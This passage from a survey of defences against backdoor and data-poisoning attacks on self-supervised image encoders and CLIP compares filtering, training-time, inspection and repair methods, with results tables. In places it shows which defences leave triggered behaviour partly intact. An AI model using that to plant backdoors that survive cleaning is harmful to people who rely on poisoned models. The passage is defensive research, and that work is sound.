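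With BYOL and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, PatchSearch found 98% of the roughly 650 poisoned images. It removed about 1,115 images, of which about 40% were harmless. The table shows how this affected the patch attack of Saha and colleagues on ImageNet-100. Each cell gives the number of false positives among 4,950 triggered images, followed by clean accuracy.

| Method and poisoning rate | No defence | PatchSearch | Encoder trained on clean data |
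|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, 0.5% | 2,080 / 66.5% | 33 / 66.4% | 25 / 65.7% |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 703 / 50.0% | 37 / 49.7% | 35 / 49.7% |
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 1,709 / 70.6% | 40 / 70.2% | 27 / 70.5% |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 2,536 / 70.7% | 76 / 70.1% | 27 / 70.5% |

PatchSearch removes almost all of the backdoor, and clean accuracy falls by less than a point. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because the defender has to pre-train twice. The first encoder must also learn the backdoor well enough for the search to find it. A small MoCo v2 network did not learn it well enough, so Tejankar and colleagues filtered its data with a larger MoCo v3 encoder. Running PatchSearch on a clean dataset removes about 6,000 harmless pictures and slightly lowers accuracy.

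PatchSearch also worked when the target class came from a different dataset. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned pictures of one kind of food to ImageNet-100 and built a classifier for 101 kinds of food. False positives rose from 28 with a clean encoder to 3,127 with the poisoned one, and PatchSearch cut them to 32. It did nearly as well against Wang and colleagues' no-label attack, which also used a patch. But the method assumes a patch smaller than the main object in the picture, so these results don't show that it would find the faint patterns of CTRL or BLTO.

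Li and colleagues tested a different kind of filter against CTRL. They had noticed that the embeddings of triggered pictures fall among those of the target class but are much closer to one another than the embeddings of clean pictures in any class. Their filter trains an encoder on the suspect data, removes the pictures in the densest clusters of embeddings, and trains again on the rest. They tested a broad setting, which removes more pictures, and a narrow one, using SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

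| Poisoning rate and setting | Poisoned pictures removed | Poisoned pictures left | Clean pictures removed | Attack success rate after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, broad | 96.6% | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1%, narrow | 80.1% | 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5%, broad | 98.8% | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5%, narrow | 97.8% | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

Without the filter, CTRL's success rate in this study was 98%, and chance is about 10%. The broad setting nearly stops the attack at a 1% poisoning rate but discards a tenth of the clean data. In the last row, the filter removed almost 98% of the poisoned pictures and the attack still succeeded more than half the time, so the share of poison removed can be a misleading measure of how well a filter works. A slower clustering program found 99.6% of the poisoned pictures at the 1% rate and removed no clean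 ones. It took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds, which is little compared with the time needed to pre-train a large encoder, but nobody has shown how it would scale to a web-sized dataset.

When images have captions, a filter can check those too. The similarity filter in *TraceGuard* removed nearly all the pairs from the simplest attacks on CLIP but missed most of the pairs from later ones. Huang and colleagues instead compare each pair's embedding with its neighbours. They found that poisoned pairs have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, and that standard outlier detectors can use this to clean Conceptual Captions in about 15 minutes on four high-end processors. This can be consistent with the dense clusters that Li and colleagues found, because a small, tight cluster looks dense if we compare each picture only with its nearest few neighbours, and sparse once the comparison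 extends beyond the cluster.

### During training: weakening the association

Some defences leave the poison in the data and change how the encoder learns from it. The simplest is i-CutMix, an existing augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image onto another. Tejankar and colleagues found that it reduced false positives from 1,709 to 242 with MoCo v3, from 2,080 to 365 with BYOL and from 703 to 124 with MoCo v2. It needs no clean data, and it raised clean accuracy by about five points with both versions of MoCo. Combining it with PatchSearch cut false positives to between 19 and 29, about the same as for clean encoders.

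For i-CutMix to work, the pasted piece has to come from a real picture. For one target class, i-CutMix cut false positives from 1,412 to 268, but there were still 1,333 when the pasted square was black and 1,480 when it was random noise. Tejankar and colleagues think that pasting pieces of real pictures trains the encoder not to rely on any one small region. If so, i-CutMix should help most against patch triggers.

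Changing the crops can help against composite attacks, which work when one crop shows the target object and the other shows the trigger. Zhang and colleagues proposed localized cropping, which takes both crops from nearby parts of a picture so that they tend to show the same things. The method requires no labels or clean data. It reduced CorruptEncoder's success to about chance and lowered clean accuracy only modestly, whereas removing random cropping altogether halved clean accuracy.

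Li and colleagues tested adding random noise to the training pictures as a defence against CTRL. The attack kept working at moderate noise levels. A higher level reduced its success rate to 16% but also lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The researchers point out that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell how much noise is enough.

### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

The attacks on CLIP with false captions depend on training a picture to match its caption again and again. RoCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) introduced in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, interrupts this by giving pictures other captions for part of the training. It works as follows:

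1. Before training, fill a pool with the embeddings of randomly chosen captions, equal in number to about 2% of the dataset.
2. In every third epoch, compare each picture with the captions in the pool and find the most similar one.
3. Train the picture to match that caption instead of its own.
4. After each batch, add the batch's captions to the pool and drop the oldest ones.
5. In the other epochs, train CLIP in the usual way.
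6. Throughout, apply random changes to the pictures and the captions, such as cropping a picture or replacing a word with a synonym.

A clean picture of a dog will usually get another caption about a dog, so the swap does little harm. Suppose an attacker has put a trigger on a picture of a dog and paired it with a caption about a banana. Early in training, the picture's embedding is still far from those of captions about bananas, so the picture gets some other caption, and the model has less chance to link the trigger to bananas.

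Yang and colleagues trained models on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, including 150 with a trigger. The backdoor worked on 78% of triggered pictures after ordinary training and on none after training with the RoCLIP defence. Targeted poisoning without a trigger worked on 15 of 16 pictures after ordinary training and on 2 of 16 with RoCLIP. RoCLIP requires no clean data, and in a smaller test it added only about 6% to training time.

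The effect on clean accuracy depends on how the model is used. When Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image encoder, accuracy rose on nine of ten datasets, for example from 70.5% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%, although they describe the model's zero-shot accuracy as similar to that of ordinary CLIP.

They also tested the parts of RoCLIP separately, on 100,000 pairs. The table gives attack success rates and the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10.

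| Training | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Random changes only | 12.5% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.7% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Random changes alone nearly eliminated the backdoor and gave the highest accuracy. The caption pool, the method's new idea, made a clear difference only for targeted poisoning. On the same small dataset, the full method also reduced the success rates of three other backdoor attacks from between 28% and 97% to less than 1%. One of these attacks left the captions unchanged.

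Augmentation may not be enough to protect CLIP. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) added a loss to pre-training that compares altered copies of each picture and of each caption, but three of the four backdoor attacks it tested still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. It used a larger dataset than RoCLIP, with 1,500 poisoned pairs, and trained for more than twice as many epochs. It also left the ordinary matching of pictures and captions in place, while RoCLIP applies its random changes to that matching. Any of these differences could explain why the results conflict.

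RoCLIP can noticeably reduce a model's performance when it has to withstand a lot of poison, as its designers later acknowledged. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024) presents their next method, SafeCLIP, which tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the matching altogether. It first trains the image and text encoders separately for five epochs, so that a poisoned picture of a dog is grouped with other dog pictures and its banana caption with other banana captions. One gentle pass of ordinary CLIP training then loosely links pictures and captions, after which most clean pairs match much better than poisoned ones.

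SafeCLIP fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarity scores and treats only the pairs with very high scores as safe. It trains the two encoders to match pictures with captions only on the safe pairs, trains each encoder separately on the rest, and gradually enlarges the safe set. In the best case, only 0.000375% of the safe set was poisoned. Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on three datasets, with at most 0.15% of the pairs poisoned. They report that it reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, and that of several backdoor attacks from up to 100% to 0%, without harming accuracy. Like RoCLIP, it needs no clean data.

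*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (September 2025) also gives pictures new captions. RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole picture with one for the whole caption. The newer method compares sets of features from parts of the picture and parts of the caption, using optimal transport to measure how closely the two sets can be matched. The paper reports lower attack success rates and better zero-shot and linear-classifier accuracy than earlier defences.

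### After training: inspecting the encoder

Someone who downloads an encoder usually can't filter its data or change its training, but they can look for a backdoor and try to remove it. Neural Cleanse needs a classifier, but two tools from 2023, DECREE and SSL-Cleanse, work on the encoder directly. DECREE searches for a small pattern that, when added to unrelated pictures, gives them nearly the same embedding. If a very small pattern is enough, it reports a backdoor. SSL-Cleanse sorts clean pictures into clusters and, for each cluster, looks for a pattern that moves other pictures into it. It checks whether one cluster needs an unusually small pattern, and it can retrain the encoder to ignore the pattern it finds.

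Good evidence supports the premise behind these tools. In a poisoned CLIP model, Bansal and colleagues found that triggered pictures clustered together, far from their clean versions. The average cosine similarity between a picture and its triggered copy was about 0.2, compared with 0.8 in a clean model. Dai and colleagues use the same closeness among triggered pictures as a watermark. But searching for small patterns suits patches better than triggers that cover the whole picture, and Neural Cleanse's low scores for CTRL's trigger suggest that this matters.

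Another way to inspect a model is to use a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Li and colleagues considered this impractical for self-supervised learning because it can require thousands of models (4,096 in their example), each of which would have to be pre-trained separately.

### Distilling and cleaning the encoder

Distillation trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect encoder on clean pictures. Saha and colleagues train the student to reproduce the suspect encoder's similarity scores between each picture and a set of others. The clean pictures never show the trigger, so the student is not trained to copy the suspect encoder's response to it.

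They tested this on MoCo v2 encoders with 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned. The last row shows what PatchSearch achieved in the same set-up.

| Defence | Clean data needed | False positives | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| Distillation | 25% of the dataset | 38 | 44.6% |
| Distillation | 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| Distillation | 5% | 54 | 32.1% |
| PatchSearch | None | 50 | 49.4% |

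Even the smallest clean set removed nearly all of the backdoor, given that even a clean encoder has about 23 false positives. The size of the clean set mostly affects accuracy. With a quarter of ImageNet-100, about 32,000 pictures, the student still lost 5.5 points of accuracy. PatchSearch lost less than one point without any clean data, but it requires the original training data, so someone who has only the encoder can't use it.

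CleanCLIP repairs a backdoored CLIP model. The user continues training it on clean picture-caption pairs with the sum of two losses. One is the usual loss, which matches pictures with captions. The other compares pictures only with altered copies of pictures, and captions only with altered copies of captions, so the model learns about each without relying on the link the attacker created.

Bansal and colleagues trained models on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then cleaned the models with 100,000 pairs. The table gives the attack success rate and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, including results for each loss used alone.

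| Attack | No defence | Picture–caption loss only | Separate losses only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% / 19.1% | 99.8% / 18.5% | 0.9% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 18.1% |
| Blended pattern | 99.5% / 18.3% | 99.0% / 17.8% | 0.5% / 11.1% | 9.8% / 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% / 18.8% | 98.0% / 17.9% | 0.0% / 12.8% | 0.1% / 18.7% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 83.6% / 19.3% | 70.1% / 18.4% | 0.9% / 13.4% | 11.1% / 19.0% |

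Continuing the usual training hardly affects the backdoor, even on clean data. Training with separate losses for pictures and captions removes it but also damages the match between them that zero-shot classification depends on. CleanCLIP preserves most of that match but leaves some of the backdoor. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, the model still assigns about 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures to the target class, a hundred times the chance rate.

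The amount of clean data matters a lot against patch attacks. With 50,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack still succeeded half the time. The source of the data also matters. When the clean pairs came from each of two other collections, the patch attack succeeded 29% of the time with one and 2.5% with the other, and zero-shot accuracy fell to about 15% in both cases.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a more accurate model, OpenAI's CLIP, which they poisoned by continuing its training on 500,000 pairs. Cleaning it with 250,000 pairs reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and zero-shot accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. A backdoor learned during the original pre-training, rather than in this short extra round of training, might be harder to remove.

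### Does ordinary fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Many users fine-tune the whole encoder on labelled data for their own task, so using this as a defence takes no extra work. An earlier study had found that suitable fine-tuning removes almost all backdoors, so Wang and colleagues tested whether it removes their no-label backdoor. The table combines their results with three others. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate before and after the user fine-tuned the whole network.

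| Study | Attack | Encoder and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No-label, clustering-based | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | No-label, contrastive | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 70.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | No-label, clustering-based | SimCLR, ImageNet-100 | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | No-label, contrastive | SimCLR, ImageNet-100 | 74.5% | 24.6% |
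| Li and colleagues | CTRL | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | Patch | MoCo v3, ImageNet-100 | 34.5% | 13.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Patch, false captions | CLIP, ImageNet | 99.9% | 0% |

Fine-tuning weakened every attack but removed only the one on CLIP. The image-only backdoors kept about four fifths of their success on CIFAR-10 and between a tenth and two fifths on ImageNet-100. The no-label attack wasn't unusually persistent. When Wang and colleagues used labels to choose the poisoned pictures, the success rates after fine-tuning were 67.6% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on ImageNet-100.

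The CLIP result doesn't depend on a lot of labelled data. Bansal and colleagues used 50,000 labelled pictures, but the patch attack's success rate also fell to 0% with 5,000. Clean accuracy was then only 12%. Some of the drop may come from switching from zero-shot classification to a trained classifier, since Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work with zero-shot classification and fail with a trained classifier. The other rows use a trained classifier both before and after the defence.

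Pruning takes less work than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried a method that decides what to remove by inspecting only a network's weights, without the clean pictures that the earlier, failed pruning method relied on. It removes the parts most likely to react strongly to small changes in the input. It reduced CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 14.3%, close to chance, and clean accuracy from 82.1% to 80.4%. The right amount of pruning fell within a much narrower range than for a supervised network. Li and colleagues chose how much to prune by watching how accuracy changed as they removed more, which requires some labelled pictures.

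They also combined pruning with the density filter, using the narrow setting that had left about 100 poisoned pictures in the data. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack success rate was 43.8%. Pruning the retrained encoder lowered it to 12.6%, with a clean accuracy of 79.6%.
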